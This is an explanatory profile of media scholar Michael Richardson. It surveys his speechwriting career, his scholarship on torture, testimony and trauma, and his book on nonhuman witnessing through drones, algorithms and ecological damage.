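# Michael Richardson: media scholar of witnessing, trauma and technology at UNSW Sydney

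## Education, speechwriting and posts at UNSW Sydney

Michael Richardson is an Australian media scholar at UNSW Sydney (the University of New South Wales). He studies how people bear witness to violence, and what changes when drones, algorithms and other machines do part of the witnessing. He has written two academic books: *Gestures of Testimony* (2016), on torture in literature, and *Nonhuman Witnessing* (2024), on war, data and ecological damage. More recently he has worked on automation and military technology, and he often comments in the media on drones and surveillance. Before he became an academic he worked in politics, mostly as a speechwriter.

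Richardson uses the terms witnessing, testimony, trauma and affect in nearly everything he writes. Witnessing is perceiving an event in a way that carries a duty to respond to it or tell others about it. Testimony is the account a witness gives, in court, in writing or in another form. Trauma is what an overwhelming event leaves in the mind and body of a person who could not make sense of it as it happened. In *Torture in Modern Literature and Culture* (2017), an interview about his first book, Richardson called it "a splinter of the past" that keeps coming back instead of settling into memory. Affect, the hardest of the four terms, is the capacity of a body to affect other bodies and be affected by them. It includes named emotions and also the jolt or pull that people feel before they have a word for it.

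Suppose a car hits a cyclist at a crossing. Affect is the flinch that spreads among the people on the kerb before anyone has had time to think. A woman who stays behind because somebody ought to tell the police what happened is witnessing, and the statement she signs is her testimony. The cyclist is suffering from trauma if, a year later, the sound of brakes still makes them freeze and they still can't put the moment of impact in order.

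### From Sydney to Ottawa

Richardson has an honours degree from UNSW, a master's in international relations from the London School of Economics and a doctorate from Western Sydney University. His staff page, UNSW's *Associate Professor Michael Richardson*, doesn't date the degrees, but it lists a UNSW prize for service and leadership, the Heinz Harant Award, in 2006. He recalled in Policy Prompt's *In Our Computational World, What Do We Know?*, a podcast episode from a Canadian think tank, that he went to work on Kevin Rudd's 2007 campaign just after finishing his master's. Rudd led the Australian Labor Party back into government that year. Richardson remembers the time as exciting and says he is less enthusiastic about Labor now.

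He moved to Canada shortly afterwards. In 2008 he got the chance to write a test piece for Jack Layton, leader of the New Democratic Party (NDP), the social democratic party of Canada's labour movement. Stephen Harper, the prime minister, called an election a few days later, and Richardson learned speechwriting during the campaign. The NDP won 18 per cent of the vote and 37 seats. The party then hired him as a full-time speechwriter, a job he held for "a year and a half, two years". The shorter figure looks closer, because in *Ghosting Politics*, an article about the job, Richardson (2017) writes that he left more than a year before the NDP's breakthrough at the May 2011 election, which means he had gone by the spring of 2010.

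Climate change and war, which Richardson later studied, came into the speeches, but he wrote mostly about jobs. The global financial crisis was closing mills and hurting steel towns, and Layton wanted to speak for the people who worked in them. Richardson told Policy Prompt that the job mainly taught him craft. He learned to write on command and for many different audiences, which he says has served him well in academia, where the rules are different. He described *Nonhuman Witnessing* as an academic, theoretical book that wasn't meant for a large public, but hoped its prose was still clear enough to follow. He also said he learned "what it meant to have a voice", which is roughly the subject of the 2017 article.

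### "Ghosting Politics"

The article grew out of a talk that Richardson gave to a writing-programs conference in 2015, which UNSW's *Select Publications* lists as "Ghosts in the Political Machine". It mixes memoir with theory and begins with the practical question of who owns the words in a political speech. Everyone knows that politicians employ speechwriters, and the profession's first rule is that the words don't belong to the writer.

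Richardson's main case is a long quarrel between Paul Keating, Labor prime minister of Australia from 1991 to 1996, and his speechwriter Don Watson. In December 1992, at Redfern Park in Sydney, Keating became the first sitting prime minister to take responsibility for the violent dispossession of Australia's Indigenous peoples. Ten years later Watson published a memoir that described writing such speeches. Keating never forgave him, and in a 2010 newspaper piece he insisted that Watson could not claim the sentiments of the speeches as his own, because their force came from the person who held power. Tom Clark, a literary scholar and another former speechwriter, has narrowed the dispute to word-smithing, meaning who put the sentences together.

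Richardson thinks this still misses what hurt. Democratic politics, he argues, demands that a leader have one cohesive identity, and nobody has that kind of identity alone. People are different at work, at home and in the Wednesday basketball league, and who they are takes shape in their dealings with others. He uses the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon's word *transindividual* for what exists between people and belongs to none of them singly. Speeches are an unusually clear case. The writer works with the leader's voice in mind, the leader delivers the words in person, the crowd responds, and the public figure emerges from this exchange. That figure seems to be the leader's own work as long as the writer stays hidden, and on this reading Watson's offence was refusing to stay hidden.

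Richardson's explanation is attractive, but a simpler one is that two proud men both wanted credit for a famous speech. Keating's complaint, as Richardson quotes it, is about authority, which fits the simpler explanation well enough. Richardson poses part of his account as questions, such as whether Keating was "simply confronted" by an identity he shared with others, and the evidence doesn't seem to support a firmer claim.

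Richardson is more certain about his own experience. He rarely travelled with Layton. He wrote speeches in Ottawa for towns he knew only as names on a map, and he usually watched them on a screen or read about them in press clippings. Layton had spent a summer talking to laid-off workers and once told him to "use a story" from the tour. Richardson didn't know the stories, and he couldn't bring himself to ask which one because the question would have shown how far apart they were. He describes a steady, low-level anxiety about never being quite in step with Layton, and he remembers hearing Layton's voice in his head as he typed. He says he cannot know whether he affected Layton in turn. He writes that nothing in his best speeches showed that he had written them, then adds, "Or so I like to believe." Layton died of cancer in 2011, so there is only Richardson's account of how they worked together.

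In the article, Richardson also explains why a former speechwriter should care about affect, which he treats as what ties a politician to a public. Layton's optimism struck many Canadians as naive in his early years as leader but as sincere by 2011, and Richardson attributes the party's rise partly to Layton's ability to be warm and present with strangers. Politicians can use fear in the same way, he writes, stoking it until people accept mass surveillance, the indefinite detention of refugees, or torture.

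### The doctorate and its novel

Early in 2009 Barack Obama, newly in office, declassified the memos in which the Bush administration's lawyers had argued that brutal interrogation was legal. Richardson was following events from Layton's office in Ottawa and, as he wrote in *Torture in Modern Literature and Culture*, "became obsessed with how torture was articulated and authorised". He said he had always understood the world through writing and wanted to understand torture the same way, which led him to a PhD on torture, literature and politics.

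On 29 October 2010, Richardson gave a seminar on torture, bodies and narratives at Western Sydney's Writing & Society Research Centre. Over the next three years he spoke on the subject at conferences in Prague, London and around Australia. The Australasian Association of Writing Programs gave him a postgraduate prize in 2011. He and Meera Atkinson edited the essay collection *Traumatic Affect*, published in 2013.

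Richardson's doctorate included a novel as well as scholarship, and the novel raised the question of what right a writer has to invent a torture victim's experience. Richardson (2012) took up that question in *Who Speaks?* while he was at Western Sydney. He drew on the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben, who writes about state power over bare life, and suggested that literary testimony to torture is necessary, even from a fiction writer, because torture subjects a body to the power of the state. In 2014 the publisher Text awarded him a fellowship from Varuna, a writers' centre, to develop the book. The novel was still in progress in November 2017, according to the author's note to "Ghosting Politics". UNSW's online list of his books contained no fiction in April 2026.

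### Academic posts and titles

Richardson was a lecturer in UNSW's School of the Arts and Media by March 2017, when he submitted "Ghosting Politics" and was interviewed about his first book. He taught media theory and political communication. That year his faculty gave him its prize for the best monograph by an early-career researcher, presumably for *Gestures of Testimony*, his only monograph at the time. It also gave him a teaching prize in 2018.

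His next title was senior research fellow. Two biographies, UNSW Allens Hub's *Michael Richardson* and *Michael Richardson* from UiT, a Norwegian university (about September 2020), link the title to a three-year grant for early-career researchers (a DECRA) that he held from 2019 to 2021. He probably took the title when the grant began, though neither biography gives a starting date. In 2020 he won his faculty's award for early-career achievement, which recognises research since the PhD (UNSW, *Congratulations to our Dean's Research and HDR Award winners*, 2020). The ABC, Australia's national broadcaster, also named him one of its Top 5 humanities researchers that year.

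He was an associate professor by July 2024, when the web address of UNSW's *Select Publications* included that rank. He was therefore promoted between late 2020 and mid-2024.

Alongside his university post, he has a role at ADM+S, the Australian Research Council Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society. The centre studies the effects of computer systems that make or recommend decisions, and how such systems should be designed and regulated. Julian Thomas of RMIT University directs it, and its chief investigators work at nine universities. According to ADM+S's *Automation and the future of human and planetary health* (2026), the centre's October 2026 symposium was about the effects of automation on health and the environment.

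Richardson became a chief investigator at ADM+S in the first half of 2026. His ADM+S profile page, *Michael Richardson*, still listed him as an associate investigator on 31 January. By 11 June he was listed on ADM+S's *Chief Investigators* page, and on 14 June he was not on its *Associate Investigators* page. His UNSW staff page gave the older title in April, which may have been correct at the time.

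The centre describes the two roles in similar terms. Chief investigators "lead and drive" its research programs and focus areas, while associate investigators "lead and contribute to" them. The chief investigators are the smaller, more senior group, with 22 listed in June against 42 associate investigators. Richardson's work there seems to have changed less than his title. Both versions of his profile list him as co-leader of a project on the automation of public and shared space, and his entry among the chief investigators lists no program for him to run.

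UNSW's pages are inconsistent about whether he has also become a full professor. In February 2026 UNSW's *Media & Cultural Studies* listed him as "Professor" alongside colleagues listed as associate professors, so this was not just a loose courtesy title. By April the web address of his publication list also contained "professor". But that same month his staff page listed him as an associate professor in both the heading and the text, and so did ADM+S in August.

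The ADM+S page is weaker evidence than its date suggests. Whoever updated it changed one word without fixing the grammar, so it now calls Richardson "an Chief Investigator", and they could easily have missed a promotion too. A typo is only limited evidence of that, however.

A promotion around the start of 2026 would explain all of these pages if the biographies had not yet been updated. But a staff list and a web address aren't enough to confirm a promotion, so without an announcement from UNSW, "associate professor" is the safer title.

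### The Media Futures Hub and the Autonomous Media Lab

Richardson co-directs two research groups at UNSW. One is the Media Futures Hub, whose scholars work on justice, media and emerging technologies. Its topics include community and First Nations media, drones and autonomous systems, data justice and everyday uses of media technology. The group calls its research "interventionist", meaning that members want to help build fairer futures as well as analyse the present.

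The hub existed by 2021, since the Allens Hub biography from the years of his grant already lists Richardson as co-director. ADM+S's *Tanja Dreher* lists Dreher, a UNSW media scholar who works on political listening and data justice, as another co-director. She also co-convenes the hub's data justice stream. The hub makes a podcast, and in October 2024 it co-hosted a workshop for doctoral students on finding postdoctoral work, which the Media Futures Podcast recorded.

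In December 2025 the hub held a two-day symposium on media futures in times of crisis. Dreher's *'Media Futures in Times of Crisis' Symposium, 4-5 Dec, UNSW Sydney* lists Richardson on the organising team, and the programme put him on the panel for the hub's future technologies stream.

Much less is public about the Autonomous Media Lab. Richardson's biographies at UNSW and ADM+S list him as its co-director but don't include its founding date, its purpose or who directs it with him. His Allens Hub biography mentions the Media Futures Hub but not the lab, which suggests that the lab, or at least his role in it, came later.

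## Gestures of Testimony: torture and literary witness

On 16 April 2009, while Richardson was working for Layton, the US Justice Department released four memos on waterboarding and other CIA methods. It did so in response to a long-running lawsuit by the ACLU, according to the civil liberties group's statement *Justice Department Releases Bush Administration Torture Memos* (2009). The memos turned Richardson's attention to torture, and he read them alongside a leaked Red Cross report containing testimony from prisoners at the CIA's secret "black sites". He found the testimony very powerful, but noticed that the prisoners' stories all kept to one genre, the human rights testimony. He recalled in Bloomsbury Literary Studies' *Q&A with Michael Richardson* (2016) that he began to wonder what fiction could do that factual testimony couldn't.

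In *The Body in Pain* (1985), the American literary scholar Elaine Scarry made the well-known argument that severe pain destroys language. A torturer demands answers while inflicting pain that reduces the prisoner's voice to a scream. If she is right, there is reason to doubt that fiction about torture can do much, because the novelist is trying to describe an experience that leaves people without words.

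### The right to write about torture

In *Who Speaks?*, Richardson reports that when he told people he was writing a novel about torture, they raised their eyebrows and changed the subject. He worried about his right to write about torture because he had never tortured anyone or been tortured.

Richardson starts with the memoirs that David Hicks, Murat Kurnaz and Moazzam Begg published about their time in American detention. Officials and the public questioned the facts in these books instead of reading them for the experience. Richardson thinks this leaves room for literature to work alongside eyewitness accounts. He compares a woman who sees a murder from her window with a crime writer who builds a story around it. People judge the woman's account by whether it matches the evidence, and the story by how it affects readers. On this view, nobody starts with a right to write about torture,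 and whether the writing is legitimate depends on its effect.

That doesn't quite settle the matter, because a writer can't know beforehand what a novel will do, and a survivor might reasonably object to a stranger's use of their pain even if the novel turned out well. Richardson seems to feel this too. He admits to "the shame of faking it" and suggests the shame is useful because it keeps a writer honest about why the subject attracts him.

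In the article, Richardson also explains why he changed his plan for the novel. He had meant to write about a young Australian whom the Americans detain and torture, but sympathy for the victim came to seem too easy, "a position without complication". He had been reading and watching torturers describe themselves. One was an American interrogator who had thought about cutting off a prisoner's fingers. Another, who had worked for the Greek junta, talked about that work in the family kitchen while his wife cooked. Their ordinariness struck him, so he gave the novel a young American who enlists after 9/11, trains as an interrogator and gradually becomes a torturer at Bagram Air Base in Afghanistan. He argues that bystanders need to hear the torturer as well as the victim to understand their own complicity, though he more or less takes that complicity for granted. He also worries that giving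 the torturer a voice might make torture look legitimate.

As he wrote these scenes, his shoulders tightened and his face twisted, and the mood was hard to shake off afterwards. He calls this contagion, meaning that affect passes from the imagined interrogator to the writer. He even claims that the writing changed the possibility of his becoming a torturer himself, though the effects he describes are weak evidence for that.

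### The dispute with earlier trauma theory

The collection *Traumatic Affect* grew out of a public symposium that Richardson and Meera Atkinson held in Sydney in April 2011. Their introduction (Atkinson and Richardson, 2013) takes up the trauma theory of the 1990s, whose leading figures included the literary scholars Cathy Caruth and Shoshana Felman. They stressed that trauma is felt late, because the event happened too fast to register. They combined psychoanalysis with deconstruction, a way of reading that looks for the places where a text's meaning breaks down, and treated silences and gaps in a text as marks of trauma. In Richardson's summary, they held that writing about trauma depends on a paradox, because the writer has to speak what cannot be spoken.

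Atkinson and Richardson thought this approach had reached its limit at the body, so they turned to two accounts of affect. The American psychologist Silvan Tomkins studied specific inborn responses such as shame and disgust. Richardson usually uses the term in a broader sense, which comes from the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who followed Spinoza. Brian Massumi, who builds on Deleuze, describes affect as "something that happens too quickly to have happened". Trauma is usually described in very similar terms, which helps explain why affect theory and trauma theory seemed a natural match, though similar definitions don't prove that they describe the same process.

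The editors defined traumatic affect broadly, as the relations through which people experience trauma, pass it on and represent it. They reprinted an essay by Felman as the opening chapter and called it "something of a foundation" for the rest. In his own chapter, Richardson suggested that a writer could convey pain through time, using the delay before an event sinks in and the long period afterwards. Another contributor, Magdalena Zolkos, wrote about the scene in the Holocaust documentary *Shoah* in which a barber breaks off his testimony. She argued that his silence and gestures still communicate, but outside language. Her argument is close to the idea in the title of the book Richardson published three years later.

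*Gestures of Testimony* (Richardson, 2016) applied the approach to the war on terror, using material such as legal memoranda, prisoners' poems, films and novels. Richardson states his objection to Caruth and Felman most plainly in *Torture in Modern Literature and Culture*. He says trauma is a problem for language and the psyche, but also one "of the body in the world and of its relation to other bodies". A critic who stops at the paradox has identified where language fails but hasn't asked how that failure affects the reader or anyone else.

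Bloomsbury Literary Studies quotes Richardson's argument that torture is "always in relation to something else", such as a torturer, a state or a feeling like shame. Other scholars tend to describe it as cutting the victim off from the world. Torture does attack a prisoner's ties to the world, but it also forces an intense tie to the person causing the pain. The damage afterwards lies partly in those ties too. A survivor may flinch when his wife reaches across him for the light switch, because the way he relates to another person's body has changed. Richardson concludes that literary witness has to make readers feel such changes as well as mark where language fails.

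### Biopower and the Torture Memos

Richardson uses the idea of biopower, or state power over life itself, to explain what the state wants from a tortured body. The French philosopher Michel Foucault traced biopower to the nineteenth century, when governments began to treat people as populations they could count and manage. It includes national health systems and human rights codes as well as police databases, so it isn't always sinister. Richardson gives the example of having your fingerprints scanned when you enter the United States.

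Giorgio Agamben added the "state of exception", in which a government controls people by suspending the law that would protect them. Richardson's main example is Guantánamo, a prison that the US government believed it had placed outside its domestic law but fully within its military power. Agamben also argued that modern power aims above all to keep people merely surviving. Richardson applies this to the war on terror, in which the prisoner is kept alive, the government can claim that American ideals are intact, and official talk of threats and necessity drowns out what the prisoner has to say. This account is too simple as history, because two prisoners died at Bagram in December 2002 after American soldiers beat them. But it does capture how much the government relied on being able to claim that its methods caused no lasting harm.

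The memos supplied the legal basis for saying so. US law defines torture partly by intent, and the government's lawyers read that requirement very narrowly. A letter from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel repeats their central formula, that severe pain "must be the defendant's precise objective". In a memo of 1 August 2002, Bybee (2002), who headed the office, approved interrogation methods after concluding that the people using them would not have that specific intent. His colleague John Yoo added in a later memo that a defendant could rebut a charge of intending severe mental pain by showing that he believed in good faith that his conduct wasn't torture.

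Two interrogators could waterboard two prisoners in exactly the same way, one to cause agony and the other to get the name of a courier. The second regards the agony as a by-product, so on the lawyers' reading only the first has committed torture. Richardson argues that whether torture happened then depends on what the interrogator intended, which is almost impossible to prove. He adds that the lawyers unintentionally tied interrogator and prisoner together, since the meaning of what the prisoner suffered depends on the interrogator's mind.

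The documents support the first half of this, though intent was only one line of defence. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which catalogues the office's opinions, notes that another August 2002 memo, later rescinded, limited torture to extreme pain and suggested that necessity or self-defence might excuse it anyway. The tie between torturer and tortured is more of a literary insight, and one could argue instead that the lawyers' test makes the prisoner's experience count for less, because no amount of pain is enough on its own to establish the crime.

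The memos also fit awkwardly with Agamben's idea of a state of exception. The lawyers reinterpreted the law against torture until the CIA's methods fell outside it, rather than suspending it. The department's own ethics investigators found that the memos "contained seriously flawed arguments", as quoted by Document Afterlives, an online archive at the City University of New York. Richardson does recognise how badly the White House wanted a "veneer of legality", which seems to describe the memos better than a state of exception does.

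### The Guantánamo poems

Prisoners at Guantánamo scratched their first poems into Styrofoam cups, which were thrown away. Later the military gave them paper. Most of the poems are still classified or no longer exist. Richardson says in *Torture in Modern Literature and Culture* that he couldn't have written the book ethically without the ones that survive. Without them, a book about the torture of these men would have been mostly other people's words.

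Richardson bases his reading of the poems on his account of biopower, in which the state keeps a prisoner alive while talking over him. Writing a poem is then a way for the prisoner to be more than alive. Agamben had written that testimony refutes the separation of survival from life "with its every word", and Richardson finds in the poems "an immense will to struggle" against the demand to submit. He also stresses that the poets were torture survivors writing in the middle of the events. This counts against any sweeping claim that trauma can't be put into words, but less against Scarry, who could reply that pain destroys language only while it lasts and that a prisoner may still write a poem afterwards.

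According to *Adnan Farhan Abdul Latif Did Not Go Quietly*, an essay on one prisoner's writing, a Defense Department review team had to clear everything released to the public from the camp, including poetry, so readers know only the poems it approved. Erin Trapp, in *The Enemy Combatant as Poet*, warns against assuming that a prisoner's poem is self-evidently testimony. Trapp reads the poems as reflections on culture and barbarism by speakers whom the world already presumes guilty. When Richardson calls some of them "stunningly beautiful" and praises their strength, he comes close to the kind of reading that Trapp distrusts, although a short interview answer leaves little room for close analysis.

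### Legal and literary testimony

Lawyers and groups such as Amnesty International need testimony with a clear chronology, specific details and plain description. Richardson doesn't dispute this, and in *Who Speaks?* he calls the eyewitness's truthful account "vital", but he objects that the legal form leaves out much of what torture is like. He often returns to Jean Améry, who wrote of his torture by the Nazis, "It was over for a while. It is still not over." A court would have trouble establishing a chronology from that statement, but a novelist can build a book on it, and Richardson thinks that fiction can bear witness to "the collapse of knowing and certainty itself".

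The memos add a practical reason to want more than legal testimony. A prisoner can tell a court how much something hurt, but can't testify to an interrogator's precise objective. A novelist can imagine the interrogator's thoughts, as Richardson was trying to do with his young American. This proves nothing about any real interrogator, so the novel can only show readers what the legal case leaves out, not supply the missing evidence.

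Richardson calls the way literature does this "gesture", a movement towards something the writer doesn't state. His clearest example is his analysis of the film *Incendies*, which Haylock (2017) describes in *Writing Trauma and Testimony*. The traumatic event takes place in a cut between two shots, so the audience never sees it and has to deal with what comes after. He finds a similar effect in Anne Michaels's novel *Fugitive Pieces*, in the tension between lyrical prose and terrible events. He also discusses Kafka's "In the Penal Colony" and fiction by George Orwell, Arthur Koestler, J. M. Coetzee and Janette Turner Hospital. He uses the television series *24* as an example of how not to represent torture, because torture in the series usually gets fast results.

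### What the reviewers doubted

In a 2017 review, *Michael Richardson. Gestures of Testimony*, Susana Onega called the book a significant contribution to trauma studies but raised two objections. The more damaging is that Richardson doesn't really depart from the common view that trauma is unspeakable and that literature has to translate it into symbols and narrative.

Haylock's review in the journal *TEXT* is much warmer, praising the book's "considerable scholarship" and finding no serious fault. However, she co-edited the special issue that carried both her review and an article by Richardson (2017), *Resonances of the Negative*. Her review also unintentionally supports Onega. Haylock reads Richardson as arguing that torture *is* unrepresentable, but the passages she quotes support both that reading and the opposite one. On page 135 he praises Michaels for gesturing at "that which can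 never be represented", while on page 165 he hopes that literature can "refuse the claims of unrepresentability".

Onega is probably right about the unspeakable, but less so about narrative. Richardson values writing that leaves the gaps open, and he wants to know how those gaps affect a reader, which is different from wanting to turn a traumatic memory into a story. His disagreement with Caruth and Felman looks smaller than he sometimes suggests, because he accepts much of their description of trauma and asks a further question about it. He and Atkinson had put it roughly this way in 2013.

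Onega's other objection is to the chapter where Richardson describes how writing about torture affected his own body. She considers it the most controversial part of the book because it contradicts T. S. Eliot's separation of the person who suffers from the mind that creates. The conflict may be less direct than she thinks, since Eliot was explaining what makes a poem good and Richardson is describing what writing does to the writer. A writer could be badly shaken while drafting and still revise calmly. *Incendies* suggests this too, since its effect depends on where somebody decided to cut. Richardson's argument is weaker when it moves from the writer to the reader. His tight shoulders are evidence that writing about torture disturbed him, but they can't show that the finished page will disturb anyone else.

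## Drones and the idea of nonhuman witnessing

The witnesses in Richardson's early work were all people. In 2017 he attended a symposium on images as testimony at the Freie Universität in Berlin, where Jonas Bens asked him whether drones might become nonhuman witnesses. He returned a year later with a paper that began to answer that question, and Jan Slaby asked whether the paper would become a book. In *Nonhuman Witnessing*, Richardson (2024) credits these two questions with starting the project.

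Richardson did much of this work during his DECRA grant. UNSW's *Drone Witnessing* describes the grant project, which was about how drones and similar technologies change the way people bear witness and decide what is true or important about an event. He planned to analyse documents and creative works and do field research on new kinds of testimony, working with academics in England, the United States and Israel. He also hoped to get drone designers talking to artists and humanities scholars. The pandemic coincided with much of the grant period, and his 2020 symposium on drone cultures had to move online.

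### A drone strike from above and below

Richardson opens the book with an American air strike in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, on 21 February 2010. A Predator drone was watching three vehicles that had stopped on an empty road at dawn. Its infrared video went to a crew near Las Vegas and to image analysts in Florida, but never reached the special forces unit operating nearby. Two dozen men, women and children got out to pray. They appeared on the screens as white shapes on grey, and military staff argued over what they were before settling on "military-aged males". When the convoy later turned away from the American unit, one of the drone crew took this for a flanking manoeuvre. Soon after nine o'clock, missiles from two helicopters hit the first and third vehicles. The crew then switched to colour video and began to make out women and, eventually, children. The Pentagon counted sixteen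 dead and the villagers twenty-three.

Many people witnessed some part of this, and Richardson asks whether the drone, the network and the blackened road witnessed it too. In most accounts of witnessing, those things would be evidence that a human expert has to interpret.

Richardson had already written about the problem in an article, "How to Witness a Drone Strike" (2022), and reworked parts of it for the book's first chapter. The chapter draws on interviews with people who live under drones, including some conducted by researchers from Stanford and New York University, and on photographs, paintings and technical material about sensors.

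People on the ground often hear a drone without seeing it. One Afghan slang word for drones, *bnngina*, imitates the buzz. The United States carried out "signature strikes", which chose targets by suspicious patterns in phone and movement data instead of by name. Villagers had to guess which of their habits might look dangerous to an intelligence system they knew little about. Some stopped socialising after dark or holding community gatherings and funeral rites. Richardson treats these changes as collective witnessing, because people's daily lives reflect a threat they can't inspect directly.

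A drone's record of a strike is poor. The heat of the explosion overwhelms an infrared camera, so the moment of impact appears as a burst of white. The picture also reaches the crew two to six seconds late. Richardson uses the term *violent mediation* for technical processing that does harm, for example by isolating a person from their surroundings and marking them as a target. He regards the drone system as a witness to the violence it helps to commit, though a hostile one, and he insists that nonhuman witnessing has "no inherent ethics".

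In *The Testimony of Drones*, an essay for the *Sydney Review of Books*, Richardson explains that he sees a drone as more than a flying camera because it acts on what it detects, whether by adjusting its position in the wind or by killing someone. But much of what went wrong in Uruzgan was due to people who were inclined towards an attack and read ambiguous images as a threat. Richardson recognises this, and his account works best when he considers the people and the equipment together.

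### Studies with other researchers

The same technologies can help people who investigate air strikes. In "Framing Data Witnessing" (2023), Richardson and Heather Ford studied how Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm in conflicts, establishes authority. Data don't have authority on their own, and an outside monitor has to persuade people to trust its account over a military's. Richardson discusses Airwars in the book alongside the investigators at Bellingcat and Forensic Architecture, who combine testimony from the scene with sources such as satellite images and computer models.

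His chapter on drone strikes discusses a detailed example of this kind of work, *Conflict Urbanism: Aleppo*, a project at Columbia University. Laura Kurgan's team mapped damage to the Syrian city by comparing the brightness of pixels in successive satellite images, then added United Nations damage data and videos that people had filmed on the ground. The map shows destruction across the whole city, but for decades the US government limited commercial satellite images to half a metre per pixel, which is too coarse to make out human bodies. The videos matter partly because such images can show a ruined apartment block but not the people who lived in it.

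Richardson has also worked with other scholars on drones beyond their military use. With Anna Jackman and Madelene Veber, his research assistant on the book, he asked why the drones people expected during the pandemic had mostly not appeared. They criticised "automated aerial solutionism", roughly the belief that drones can fix social problems. With Adam Fish, he wrote about drone power in conservation, humanitarian work and policing as well as war. He and Beryl Pong edited *Drone Aesthetics* (2024), a collection on drones in war, culture and ecology.

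### The argument of the book

Richardson defines nonhuman witnessing as a set of relations that produce knowledge and responsibility "in ways that can include but neither require nor privilege human actors". The relations matter more to him than any single witness. He already understood affect as relations between bodies, and here he counts plants, databases and drones as bodies too, so an act of witnessing need not centre on a person.

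Each chapter title has a double meaning. "Witnessing Violence" is about both seeing violence and the violence that watching can do. "Witnessing Algorithms" covers both what algorithms witness and how people can witness algorithms. One of its examples is Microsoft's 2020 flight simulator, whose machine-learning model of the whole planet had an office tower where the Washington Monument should be. "Witnessing Ecologies" deals with climate change and nuclear testing, and "Witnessing Absence" with loss that people encounter through digital media, including the mining company Rio Tinto's destruction of sacred Aboriginal sites at Juukan Gorge in Western Australia. The short coda is about politics.

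The subtitle, "War, Data, and Ecology after the End of the World", refers partly to climate catastrophe. Richardson also points out that colonisation ended the worlds of many Indigenous peoples long ago, although those peoples are still here. He wants readers to give up the idea of one world that a single system of knowledge can describe.

One of Richardson's two main reasons for rejecting the human eyewitness as the only model of witnessing is historical. Courts in Athens and Rome tortured enslaved people to get truthful testimony, and much later the law still denied enslaved and Indigenous people the right to testify about violence against them. Modern science gave special authority to the supposedly neutral observer, who was by default a white man. Richardson calls this figure "Man the Witness", after the theorist Sylvia Wynter's account of "Man", the Western bourgeois figure who is treated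 as representing all humanity.

This history shows that the category of witness was never neutral. But the obvious remedy for excluding people is to let them testify, so the history doesn't show that drones should count as witnesses too.

Richardson's other reason supports his case better. Nobody can feel the planet's average temperature rise by a tenth of a degree. Scientists know about it through satellites, ocean sensors and computer models, and in Policy Prompt he agreed that such a system is a clear case of nonhuman witnessing. People design and run it, but no person perceives what it registers. Drone warfare is similar because the event is spread across continents and everyone involved perceives only part of it.

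The book has pleased reviewers who like ambitious theory. In a *Visual Studies* review quoted by Duke University Press, Mark Filipowich called the book "theoretically adventurous" and its questions important, "if not new". Richard Carter-White, reviewing it for *Social and Cultural Geography*, was more impressed by its originality.

### Algorithmic enclosure

Richardson calls the growing capture of life within computational systems *algorithmic enclosure*. The word "enclosure" recalls landowners fencing off common land. His main example in the book is Amazon, where sensors track warehouse workers and software directs their movements. Its Alexa devices turn home life into data, and its cloud business sells computing to the US military. In Policy Prompt he added Netflix recommendations and the algorithms that governments use in social services.

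Richardson is concerned that when officials depend on computers to inform their decisions, they tend to give more weight to knowledge that computers can process. He contrasts this with Indigenous fire management in Australia, which treats land as "Country", something alive with its own history and relations. He thinks fire agencies need both Indigenous and Western methods, but says they can't take two or three Indigenous principles and add them to the existing system, because the principles depend on a way of understanding the land that would be lost in the transfer.

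Richardson acknowledges that climate models are also part of this tendency, although he values what scientists have learned from them. "Enclosure" is therefore a rather blunt criticism, because it covers both military surveillance and some of the best evidence about global warming. Richardson says he isn't against science and doesn't blame one or two bad actors. The term is more useful when applied to a particular system, because one can then ask what the system leaves out and who has to live with the result.

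### Agile Condor

One such system grew out of a problem with drones, which can collect far more data than anyone can use. An American surveillance system called ARGUS-IS combined 368 sensors into a 1.8-billion-pixel camera that could cover up to ten square miles at once. At full capacity it could produce a billion gigabytes of data a day. Military networks couldn't carry that much, and there weren't enough analysts to watch it.

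Agile Condor is a computer designed to sort a drone's sensor data on board. The American company SRC Inc. developed it with the Air Force Research Laboratory, and General Atomics tested it in flight on a Reaper drone. It sits in a pod that hangs under the wing in place of one Hellfire missile. It analyses video, radar and infrared images for possible targets and sends back only the material it rates as important enough. Its design is loosely modelled on the brain, with artificial neurons that work only when a signal triggers them, which saves power.

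Suppose a Reaper with this pod flies over a valley where three vehicles have stopped by the road. The sensors register light, heat or radar echoes from everything below, including houses, goats and other traffic. The computer matches shapes in the data to types of object it has learned to recognise and ranks them. The operator might receive an image of the three vehicles with a man marked as a possible threat. She may never see the hour of ordinary traffic before it, or the goats that would explain why everyone stopped. The pod can't order a strike, but its selection narrows what she will consider.

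The analysts in the Uruzgan case could argue over the whole video feed, whereas Agile Condor's software chooses the images before anyone can argue over them. Richardson calls the pod a witness because it gives some events significance and presents them to a person who has to respond, rather than only storing data. He also calls it "a machinic perpetrator", since it sorts the world into possible targets, and he describes the result as witnessing without evidence. The operator gets a conclusion but lacks much of the information she would need to check it.

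How far operators would defer to the pod is uncertain. In Policy Prompt, Richardson said that people are quite likely to follow a computer's recommendations, citing American judges who use sentencing software. The worry is reasonable, but drone operators work in a different setting from judges. His direct evidence about Agile Condor comes from technical papers and a two-minute promotional video. The developers reported accuracy above 90 per cent at recognising objects in test images, but one of their radar datasets dated from 1995. In the video, the pod detects a man with a rocket launcher and a facial recognition system identifies him with 98 per cent confidence, so commanders can divert a convoy and send helicopters to arrest him. Richardson is clear that none of this shows how the pod would perform in a real war.

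### Glass at Maralinga

The desert at Maralinga in South Australia is an example of Richardson's other kind of nonhuman witness, which involves no computer. Britain exploded seven atomic bombs there in 1956 and 1957, on Aboriginal land whose owners the authorities had forced out. The heat fused stretches of sand into a crust of glass. Further experiments scattered plutonium across the site, and scientists from Monash University still found it in the soil in 2021.

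The glass registers the explosion in its own structure. It doesn't select anything or send messages, and it can't classify a passer-by as a threat. Agile Condor turns an event into data that somebody can act on within seconds, whereas the fused sand can lie in the desert for decades before anyone asks what happened to it. The sand is also subjected to the violence, while the pod helps to direct it.

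Richardson discusses the glass mainly through the work of Yhonnie Scarce, a Kokatha and Nukunu artist whose peoples' country includes part of the test zone. For *Thunder Raining Poison* (2015) she hung thousands of blown-glass yams in the shape of a nuclear cloud. Yams are a traditional food, so the work connects the bomb to both the people and the land that fed them. Richardson contrasts her art with the official inquiry into the tests, which heard Aboriginal testimony but concentrated on Australian servicemen and safety procedures.

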